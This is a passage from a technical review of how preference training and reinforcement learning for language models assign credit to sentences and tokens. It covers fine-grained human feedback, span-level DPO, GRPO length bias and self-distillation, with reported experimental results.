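The lead over ordinary PPO held on all four datasets but was smaller on each. Results against ABC and SCAR were mixed. This is some evidence that the gains hold on different prompts, but the comparison leaves out the sentence-only and token-only variants, so we can't tell which granularity generalizes better. We also can't tell from a reward model's preference whether a winning answer was safer, longer or more polite.

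In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) add a penalty to DPO for tokens with unusually high log-ratios in rejected responses. They report better results than DPO in safety and mathematics, and call this cross-domain generalization. But their preference datasets cover both domains, so the results don't clearly show what the model would do in a domain absent from its training.

Researchers could test this directly by training sentence-only and token-only models on the same preferences, stopping them at the same KL divergence, and giving both the kinds of prompts described at the start, such as a request for only a number. If the token-only model answered "£100" and the sentence-only model still opened with "Happy to help!", the difference would come from how training divided the credit.

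## What changes when people mark the parts they like or dislike

A judge who prefers answer A about the jacket could also underline the sentence explaining that £80 is 80% of the price, and cross out "Happy to help!". Those marks add new information, which an automatic split of the score does not. Many different ways of assigning rewards to tokens fit votes on whole responses equally well, and the marks rule out some of them.

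A single vote doesn't record the reasons for it. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 votes from Arena, and most votes got two. Clarity appeared in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%. The voters hadn't given these reasons themselves, but other people found them plausible. When 50 raters saw pairs of responses with six possible reasons for the vote, they ticked the suggested reason more than 70% of the time.

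If a model trained on marked spans improves, the cause could be the extra information in the marks or the finer credit assignment. An experiment can separate the two effects by using the same marks at two granularities, or by keeping the granularity fixed and changing what the marks contain.

### Separate rewards for separate errors

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) was the early demonstration, with two experiments using PPO. In one, the finer rewards contained no extra information. GPT-2 learned to continue web text without toxic language, with rewards from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. One version of the model got a single score for the finished text. Another got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These rewards add up to the same total, apart from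 a constant, so this is RED's split applied to sentences.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each prompt and averaged the highest toxicity score for each prompt. This average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single score for each continuation, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text. However, the two versions were tuned separately, and the KL penalty was 0.3 for the single score but 0.1 for the sentence rewards. A weaker penalty lets the model move further from the original model for the same reward, so granularity may not explain the whole gap.

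Their experiment on long answers to factual questions did add information. The model, T5-large, answered from Wikipedia passages, and annotators marked three kinds of error in its answers. A separate reward model then learned to detect each kind:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, scored for each clause
- false or unverifiable statements, scored for each sentence
- missing information, scored once for the whole answer

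For comparison, the same annotators ranked whole answers, and an ordinary reward model learned from their rankings. Marking one answer took about six minutes, and so did ranking four. When annotators judged the trained models, they preferred the one trained on marked errors in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on rankings in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. On completeness alone, the figures were 19.5% and 9.5%.

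The reward models' accuracy suggests one reason for the difference. The model trained on rankings picked the better answer in only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The completeness model was right on 70.9% of its own pairs, and the other two classified 69.6% of clauses and 77.8% of sentences correctly. A policy trained on rankings therefore had a much poorer signal to learn from, regardless of the size of the units being scored. A useful control would have added up the three detailed rewards and assigned the total to the last token, which would have kept the information but removed the finer credit assignment.

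### How the weights changed the answers

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight of the relevance reward, keeping the weights for facts at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. The relevance and fact columns show the percentage of clauses or sentences that the reward models classified as error-free.

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant clauses | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
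| 0.4 | 75 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

The answers grew because, when relevance had a low weight, the model could raise its reward by adding true but irrelevant sentences. Before weighting, each clause earns +1 or −1 for relevance, and each sentence earns +1 or −1 for facts. After weighting, a true but irrelevant sentence with two clauses gains 0.5 for facts and loses twice the relevance weight. Its net reward is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. If the rewards were shares of a fixed score, extra sentences would not raise the total.

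Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, the average length rose from 102 to 179 as the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factual reward, the model tended to answer directly and ignore the passages, and the share of factual sentences fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Behaviour clearly changed on questions outside the training set, although they came from the same source. In the weight comparison, the units stayed the same, so the changes came from what the rewards measured and how much each counted.

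### The same corrections at two granularities

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, came closer to isolating the effect of granularity. Annotators corrected the parts of a model's image descriptions that didn't match the picture. This produced about 1,400 preference pairs, each made up of an original description and its corrected version. The researchers trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version that gave tokens in corrected segments five times the weight of other tokens.

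Human annotators then checked answers to 146 questions for hallucinations, meaning claims the image didn't support. The original model hallucinated in 74.7% of its answers. Training on an existing set of questions about images, with no corrections, lowered this to 65.1%. Adding the corrections with ordinary DPO lowered it to 57.5%, which was most of the corrections' benefit. The extra weight lowered it to 55.5%, a difference of three answers.

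However, ordinary DPO was not really giving coarse credit here. Its updates on identical tokens in identical contexts cancel, so the text before the first correction in a pair has no effect. Text after it cancels only in part, because the context now differs. When a pair differs in only one place, this makes the credit fine-grained. For example, if a judge's pair consisted of an answer and a copy with "0.8" changed to "0.9", DPO would teach the model mainly about that number, even though every token had the same coefficient.

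Translation offers a comparison without such pairs. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, used errors that professional translators had marked in the output of translation systems. These are quality annotations of single translations, not preference judgments. For a marked span with severity $w$, the loss is

$$-|w|\log(1-p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability of the whole span given the text before it. Training can lower that probability without penalizing every token. If "disguise" is wrong and consists of the tokens "dis" and "guise", the model can learn to avoid "dis" while still expecting "guise" after it. After the first error, the method ignores all unmarked text, since a better model would rarely reach it, but still penalizes any further marked spans.

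The researchers compared this with a version that penalized a whole translation if it contained any error, with DPO on pairs ranked by total severity, and with training on the error-free translations. Lower scores are better on the automatic metric in the table.

| Training | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| DPO on total severity | 3.56 | 4.06 |
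| Penalty on whole translations | 3.16 | 3.99 |
| Error-free translations only | 2.95 | 4.00 |
| Penalty on marked spans | 2.88 | 3.97 |

For translation into German, penalizing marked spans clearly worked better than penalizing whole translations. For translation into English, the two did not differ significantly on a second metric. Discarding every translation with an error, without using penalties, achieved about 95% of the improvement into German. Among the steps in the span method that used the marks, ignoring unmarked text after an error helped most into German, improving the score from 3.33 to 2.94 (lower is better), but it did not help into English.

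More detailed feedback can also help when the units being scored stay the same. *2D-DPO* (2024) compared training on one kind of score for each segment with training on separate scores for several aspects of each segment. The separate scores did better on all three benchmarks, though using one kind of score per segment still beat the other methods tested.

### Rewriting disliked spans one at a time

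*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on preferences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news articles, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators read two answers to each question, highlighted spans they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy", and chose the better answer. They marked an average of 0.5 liked and 4.7 disliked spans per answer. The full task took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the choice alone.

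The same Llama model then rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked span at a time from left to right and keeping the earlier fixes. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 steps. The researchers could build preference pairs in several ways, such as pairing the original answer with the fully rewritten one, or each version with the next.

Four people made 263 comparisons of the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and an automatic judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. The table gives Elo scores, on which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

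| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Ordinary A/B choices | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Single steps, sampled | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Single steps, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

The paper's main result is the 169-point gap between training on A/B choices and training on all the steps, which means the step-trained model would beat the A/B model about 73% of the time. But the two differed in too many ways for the gap to measure granularity. The rewrites drew on marks and reasons that the A/B choices lacked. The preferred answer in step training was a repaired one, often better than anything the model would have written unaided. The A/B model also started from the original Llama, while the others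 started from a version already fine-tuned on the full rewrites. That version scored 1377 by itself, no better than the original, but it may have been a better starting point for further training. The loss functions differed too, because the researchers chose the best one for each method on separate validation data.

The gap between full rewrites and sampled single steps is far more relevant to granularity, because both used the same annotations, starting model, loss function and number of pairs. They differed in whether a pair contained all the edits to an answer or only one. Human judges put the single steps 8 points ahead, a win rate of about 51%, and the automatic judge put them 15 points behind. Using all 1,303 steps gave a lead over full rewrites of only 22 points with human judges and 12 with the automatic one, neither statistically significant.

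This result doesn't prove that granularity has no effect. With so few human comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference between full rewrites and all steps runs from −155 to +52 points. The automatic judge gives a narrower range, from −57 to +31. One argument for the single steps is that the sample did about as well with only 277 edits, about a fifth of those in the full rewrites. But the starting model had already trained on every full rewrite, so it had seen the other edits.

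The model trained on the first edits scored 95 points lower with human judges and 167 lower with the automatic judge than the model trained on the sampled steps, though both sets had 277 pairs with one edit each. The first edits all fixed the earliest disliked span in an unrevised answer, while the sampled steps covered problems throughout the answers. Changing which single edits were used therefore affected scores more than switching between single edits and full rewrites with the same number of pairs.

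### Why DPO can collapse on near-identical pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues report that ordinary DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the single-step pairs. They used a variant called APO-down for all the edited pairs and kept DPO only for the A/B choices. They point to earlier findings that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses when the two responses are very similar.

This fits the analysis by Yuan and colleagues, in which a large overlap between the two gradients can make both answers less likely while the preferred one's lead grows. When the answers are nearly identical, the lead may also grow slowly. That keeps DPO's coefficient high, so training keeps making both answers less likely. The annotator never criticized most of the text this affects.

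A single edit may not always improve an answer. CH-Wang and colleagues note that a half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or aims, and so worse than both the original and the finished rewrite. Training on every edit would then teach the model some wrong preferences.

### How precisely people can assign credit

Finer-grained feedback from people is useful only if their marks are reliable. When all four annotators in the rewriting study marked the same 100 items, they agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact spans and the reasons for them was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since annotators didn't have to mark every problem and might well accept each other's marks. But because annotators could leave problems unmarked, an unmarked sentence is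 not necessarily a good one, and a method that rewarded every unmarked token would be treating the absence of a mark as approval.

Disagreement about exact boundaries matters less when the units are larger. In the question-answering study, annotators also rarely chose the same boundaries, but they agreed on 83% of clauses when asked whether a clause contained irrelevant or repetitive text, and on 92% of sentences when asked about factual errors. Wu and colleagues chose clauses and sentences for this reason. Rewriting also helps, because the model can change the words around a mark as well as those inside it.

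Some complaints are about what an answer leaves out, so annotators can't mark a specific passage. In the question-answering study, annotators found that 75% of the answers were missing information. If a judge dislikes answer B about the jacket because it shows no check, the complaint applies to the whole answer.

### Predicting which tokens met a criterion

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) replaces human marks with a model's predictions. Each training prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "do not include the word 'ride'", and rules or a language model check whether a response meets each one. A second model, the discriminator, predicts how relevant each token is to each criterion. It was trained on 62,714 examples labelled by a language model, so the method tests token-level credit but not human feedback on spans.

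For each criterion, a token's reward is its predicted relevance, with a plus sign if the response met the criterion and a minus sign if it didn't. The method subtracts the response's average and divides by the standard deviation. It then averages over the criteria and adds half the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_{\text{response}} + 0.5\,\hat A_{\text{token},t}$$

Suppose a ten-token response contains the forbidden word once, and the discriminator gives that token a relevance of 1 and the others 0. The token rewards are −1 for the forbidden word and 0 for the other nine tokens, with an average of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the forbidden word −3 and every other token about +0.33, so the sum is zero. If a criterion concerns every token equally, such as writing in capitals, the token-level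 part of the reward is zero.

With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the researchers tried several ways of setting the token part. For each of four benchmarks, the table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model followed every instruction.

| Token credit | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ordinary GRPO) | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 |
| Random weights | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 |
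| Discriminator with simpler labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 |
| Discriminator with full labels | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 |
| Full labels, normalized across responses | 83.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 44.7 |

The full method beat uniform credit on every benchmark, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. The simpler labels came from a prompt that asked a language model to pick out the relevant text without first deciding whether the criterion applied to the whole response. These labels were equally fine-grained but scored below uniform credit on two benchmarks. Random weights did much worse on two of the four, so dividing credit among tokens did not help by itself. The last row used the full labels but computed the average and standard deviation over all the responses to a prompt, which lets long responses dominate. This change alone lowered the IFBench score by 3.7 points, more than twice the gain from token credit.

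The full method also has more information than the uniform baseline, which rewards a response only if it meets every criterion. The token part uses the result for each criterion separately. When the response-level score was instead the share of criteria met, adding token credit still improved the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct by 0.7 to 2.4 points. But that score doesn't identify which criteria the response failed, so some of the gain could still come from the extra information.

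After training, the models had mixed results on tasks unlike instruction following. Accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark rose from 87.2% to 91.8% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 36.6% to 40.0% for a small Llama model, but fell from 74.8% to 73.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 69.6% to 66.8%. There are no matching results for uniform credit, so these changes could come from the training prompts or from reinforcement learning in general.

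## How averaging over tokens changes the length of answers

Answer length is the clearest known link between how training divides credit and how a model behaves afterwards. GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so each token counts for less in a long response. The effect this should have on length can be derived mathematically, and several groups have looked for it in trained models. Their GRPO experiments used automatic answer checkers or task scores rather than human preferences. The evidence from preferences comes from DPO.

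Leaving aside the cap on updates, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, the policy that generated the responses. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If it has 100 tokens, each token gets a penalty of 0.01, and if it has 1,000 tokens, each gets 0.001. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. For correct answers with an advantage of 1, dividing by length favours short answers.

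The update is the one that an ordinary policy gradient would make if the whole response had an advantage of $\hat A_i/|y_i|$. To see how this affects length, imagine that the model has already gone wrong in a solution. It can stop now, after 100 tokens, or carry on to 1,000 tokens and still be wrong. If both are equally likely, the average push on the logit for carrying on is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.001) - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (-0.01) = 0.00225$$

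The average update favors continuing, so the model learns to write more even though this doesn't increase its reward. Without the division by token count, stopping and continuing both have a coefficient of −1, and the average update is zero. If the solution is already on course to be correct, the signs reverse and the model learns to stop sooner.

The pushes toward shorter and longer answers can also cancel. If the model will be right half the time whether it writes 100 tokens or 1,000, the average coefficient is zero for both lengths, so dividing by length doesn't affect the choice between them. The bias therefore acts mainly where the text so far already makes success or failure likely.

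### What happened without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO replaces $|y_i|$ with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO.

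Answers got longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was comparable. Answer lengths differed similarly for a Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining.

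This is good evidence that weighting the same judgments differently can produce a different habit, because the checker, the questions and the starting model did not change. Most of the test questions came from outside the training set, but they were all mathematics, so we can't tell from this result whether either model would pad its answer when asked for only a number. Dr. GRPO has no explicit term for length, whereas Lamparth and colleagues' experiment used a length penalty, which made a model sound more confident. On-policy self-distillation can also shorten answers without such a term.

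Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which complicates the comparison. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a question with one correct answer out of eight and 0.5 for a question with four, so ordinary GRPO gives the first question about 1.5 times the weight. This factor is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't give a long wrong answer more weight than a short one. But it could shift weight toward hard questions, which may need longer answers.

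The result affects how to interpret the growth in answer length during reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its base model already used phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" in its answers. In the trained model, answers with such reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

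In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, and tracked the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. With GRPO, correct answers grew only slightly, while wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer. When the model was trained only to make its own correct answers more likely, correct and wrong answers stayed similar in length, but it solved 53.6% of the puzzles, compared with 71.4% for GRPO. When the researchers added wrong answers to that training with equal weight, wrong answers became long again.

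The pattern matches the calculation, but Samineni and colleagues had no run without the division, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The wrong answers could be longer for at least two other reasons. As the model improved, the puzzles it still got wrong were probably the harder ones, which may take longer to attempt. The experiment also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so an answer cut off before it reached a solution would count as wrong because it was long.

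The issue also occurs in PPO implementations. The PPO formula does not divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found this division in all five open-source implementations they checked. They suspect it is left over from pretraining code, where averaging is harmless because every text block has the same length.

### When the same correction makes answers longer

Taking out the division does not always shorten answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, studied GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the old and new probabilities of whole responses. For each response it multiplies the advantage by

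$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent puts the factor $1/|y_i|$ back into the update. Their corrected method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's term by $|y_i|$, which cancels it.

With the same data and settings, a Qwen model that reads images and text wrote longer answers as training went on with GRPO, and shorter ones with GSPO. Both methods divide by length, so the division alone can't explain the difference. Liu, Yin and colleagues point to the cap on updates. GSPO applies the cap to whole responses, so it discards many more tokens at once, and with the usual settings it removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones among them.

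This explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which the sign of the advantage determines whether answers are pushed to be longer or shorter. It also explains why LUSPO made answers grow faster, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. LUSPO scored up to 6.9% higher than GSPO on the 2024 AIME competition with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and up to 2.9% higher with a 7-billion-parameter one.

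Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias fairly unimportant in GRPO itself, because the contributions of correct and wrong answers are roughly balanced. That is true for decisions made while the outcome is still open, as the cancelling example shows, but less so once a solution has clearly failed. The training questions also affect answer length. With GSPO, the model's answers became shorter when the researchers trained it on one dataset of questions about charts, diagrams and science. The answers became longer when they added a second dataset of harder mathematics problems and kept the loss the same.

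### Equal tokens or equal answers

The common alternative is to divide by the total number of tokens in the group or batch. This gives every token the same weight, so the penalty per token for a wrong answer no longer shrinks as the answer gets longer. But long answers then have more influence on the overall update.

Take two correct answers of 100 tokens each, with advantages of 1, and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each, with advantages of −1. If GRPO averages within each answer, correct and wrong answers each supply half the total weight. If it averages over all 2,200 tokens, the wrong answers supply 91%. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to this because the balance between encouragement and discouragement comes to depend on length. Their method averages over the tokens of the $k$ correct answers and over those of the $G-k$ wrong answers separately,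 and then weights the two averages by the number of answers:

$$\frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{i\in S_+}\sum_t \phi_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{i\in S_-}\sum_t \phi_{i,t}$$

Here $\phi_{i,t}$ is a token's term in the objective, $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sets of correct and wrong answers, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are their total token counts. In the example, correct and wrong answers have equal weight again. If one wrong answer had 100 tokens and the other 1,900, every token in both would still get the same penalty.

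Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *EviRover*, make a similar objection for agents that use tools to inspect images and search the web. Such agents produce runs of very uneven length, partly because failed searches and repeated steps add tokens. If $L_i$ is the length of run $i$, averaging over all tokens reduces the effective number of runs in an update to

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i L_i\right)^2}{\sum_i L_i^2}$$

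When averaging over all tokens, seven runs of 500 tokens and one of 6,500 count as about 2.3 equally weighted runs. If long runs also tend to have low advantages, penalties outweigh rewards, even though GRPO makes the advantages sum to zero across runs. Fan and colleagues therefore average within each run first, which is the rule Dr. GRPO was meant to correct.

The disagreement comes from different ideas of what "unbiased" means. Liu, Chen and colleagues want the average update to follow the gradient of the expected reward, in which a longer answer contributes more terms. Fan and colleagues want every run to have the same weight, whatever its length. Huang, Zeng and colleagues regard that as a bias too, because it gives too little weight to long answers. They let longer answers count for more among the correct ones and among the wrong ones, but don't want length to affect the balance between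 the two groups. No rule can satisfy all of these aims when lengths differ. Averaging over all tokens gives the two failing continuations in the earlier example almost the same coefficient, so it creates little preference for carrying on. However, a few long answers can make the update noisy and lopsided.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared the three rules on two Qwen models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks at the end of training.

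| Training problems and model | Average within each answer | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

The balanced rule finished first in three of the four settings, mostly by small margins. It led in only two when each run was judged at its best point. Averaging over all tokens did worst with Qwen3-1.7B, whose wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones, as the objection predicts. But these scores measure only accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the models ended up with different tendencies in answer length.

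Results on agent tasks favour averaging over all tokens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on household tasks in a text world, online shopping, box-pushing puzzles and mathematics with tools. Its average score was 46.2 when they averaged over all tokens and 39.2 when they averaged within each response first. Averaging within responses did raise success on the household tasks from 62.4% to 72.6%. The biggest loss was in mathematics, where they note that response lengths varied most. Scores on one set of AIME problems fell from 50.0 to 27.6. They split each run into separate turns before averaging, so their result doesn't directly test *EviRover*'s argument about whole runs.

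### Differences that remain after the correction

If the division were the main cause of long answers, removing it should erase the difference between a model trained only on its wrong answers and one trained only on its correct answers. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained both kinds of model by computing the advantages for whole groups as usual and then discarding either the correct or the wrong answers before each update.

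With ordinary GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on wrong answers did about as well on mathematics as one trained on both correct and wrong answers. On tests outside its training domain, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 44.9% for the model trained on both and 44.1% for one trained only on correct answers. It was also more robust to misleading text in the prompt.

Dividing by length could have contributed to these differences, since it favours longer answers in one model and shorter answers in the other. Mu and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with the unbiased variant of GRPO. They also measured how much accuracy each model lost when they cut off its answers at 8,192 tokens instead of 32,768. A bigger loss suggests the model relies more on long answers. The table shows the losses in percentage points on two mathematics competitions.

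| Trained on | AIME24, ordinary GRPO | AIME24, unbiased | AMC23, ordinary GRPO | AMC23, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Correct answers only | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The model trained on wrong answers lost more in every comparison. Removing the bias narrowed the gap between the two models from 1.5 to 1.2 points on AIME24 and from 2.4 to 1.7 on AMC23. Most of the gap must therefore have another source, such as what the model learns from training only on what to avoid. Accuracy without the cut-off changed little, although the two models swapped rank on AIME24, where they had been less than a point apart.

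Mu and colleagues conclude that their findings are robust to the length bias. The retest supports this for accuracy on the two competitions, but it did not cover the tests outside the training domain or the misleading prompts, which bear most directly on what a model carries over to new situations.

Both models also lost far fewer points than the starting model, which dropped 9.6 on AIME24 and 10.4 on AMC23. Training had cut off answers at 8,192 tokens, so answers that needed more room got no reward. A limit like this can affect length however the loss weights the tokens.

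### The same choice in preference training

When GRPO uses a reward model's scores, it treats answers that score below their group's average like wrong answers, so dividing by length should make below-average answers longer and above-average ones shorter. This effect would also apply to more of the data than it does with a checker. A checker often gives all the answers to a question the same reward, which makes their advantages zero. Mu and colleagues found this for more than half the problems in two popular datasets. Reward model scores rarely tie, so almost every prompt would contribute to the update. But a reward model may give long answers higher scores, which could easily outweigh the effect of dividing by length.

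In DPO the choice is between summing and averaging the log-ratios of a response's tokens. The standard loss sums them. The averaged version is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|A|}\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\frac{\beta}{|B|}\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose the preferred answer has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 60. Each token except the last is a decision not to stop. The summed loss trains the model toward 599 of these decisions and away from 59, all with the same coefficient. If preferred answers are usually longer, the model is trained toward continuing much more often than toward stopping, though each effect is small where the model already gave continuing a high probability. The averaged loss divides each total by the answer's length, giving 599/600 and 59/60, which nearly cancel. It still penalizes the rejected answer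 for ending after 60 tokens, so it does not remove a preference for length in the data.

Averaging isn't neutral either. With unlimited data and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model, the summed loss leads to the best policy for the RLHF objective. The averaged loss leads to a different one:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

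where $c(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The length now multiplies the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and two equally good answers both have $r + c = 0.001$, a 60-token answer becomes 1.8 times as likely as before, and a 600-token answer about 400 times as likely. With $r + c = -0.001$, the long answer is the one that almost disappears. A real training run stops far short of this point, but it means that averaging can favour long answers when they are good and short ones when they are bad, which is the reverse of what the division does in GRPO.

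Experiments with preference data have mostly found that the summed loss encourages verbosity. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that DPO exploited length in both summarization and dialogue. They kept the sum and added $\alpha(|A|-|B|)$ inside the logistic function, so that the difference in length accounts for part of the judge's choice. If $\alpha$ is 0.002, the 540 extra tokens in the example add 1.08, and DPO's coefficient at the start of training falls from $0.5\beta$ to about $0.25\beta$. If the preferred answer is instead 540 tokens shorter, the coefficient rises to about $0.75\beta$. Meng and colleagues' later method, SimPO, averages the log probabilities and drops the reference model. Without the averaging, the model wrote long and repetitive answers. In these experiments, too, changing how the loss treated length changed how much the model wrote, even though the preferences stayed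 the same.

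## Style and substance: where token-level signals land

Length is the easiest part of style to measure. A model trained with separate credit for each token could also learn when to hedge, how to open a sentence, or which number to divide by. The most detailed measurements of which tokens such a signal affects come from on-policy self-distillation, which trains models on problems with known solutions. These experiments used reference solutions and automatic answer checkers, not human preferences.

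In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. The student answers a problem from the question alone. The teacher gets the same question with extra information in its prompt, usually a correct solution, and computes how probable each token of the student's answer is. It writes no answer of its own. The token score is the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

$$e_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, s, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

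where $s$ is the solution. Suppose the student writes "0.8" after "Dividing 80 by", and the solution raises that token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6. The token's score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the student writes "Wait" at a point where the solution lowers its probability from 0.20 to 0.05, the score is −1.39.

Some methods train the student to match all of the teacher's predictions at every token. Others use the score to adjust GRPO's advantage for each token. When every answer to a problem is wrong, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but matching still provides a signal.

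### What the score measures

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, worked out what this score means under one assumption: that the predictions with and without the solution come from a single consistent probability model. Bayes' rule then gives

$$e_t = \log \frac{P(s \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(s \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

A token's score is therefore the amount by which it makes the solution text easier to predict. If the extra information were only that the answer is correct, the score would be the change in the log probability of success, which is a form of potential-based shaping. But a written solution also has wording, notation and layout, and a token can score well by matching those.

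In a coding example from Shen and colleagues, the stock phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored about as high as the choice of algorithm. Their correction recomputes the teacher's log probabilities with an unrelated problem in place of the real one and subtracts a tenth of the result. This lowers the credit for tokens that would be likely for any problem. Across coding, science and tool-use tasks, the correction gave the best overall results, and the gains were clearest where ordinary self-distillation was weak.

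### How much of the signal falls on phrasing

Pan, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *RLCSD*, measured the split directly on mathematics answers, using fixed rules to sort the tokens. Digits, operators, typesetting commands and a short list of mathematical words counted as task tokens. Punctuation, line breaks, connectives such as "therefore", hedges such as "maybe" and common function words counted as style tokens, and the remaining words as neutral. The average absolute score was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, and the style and task averages for individual answers hardly overlapped.

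According to Pan and colleagues, the gap arises because a model that already has a solution writes more briefly and confidently, with less exploration. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with four existing self-distillation methods, and all four shortened its responses. Two also became unstable, and their rewards fell sharply. Responses stayed about the same length with GRPO, so GRPO's length normalization alone can't explain the shortening.

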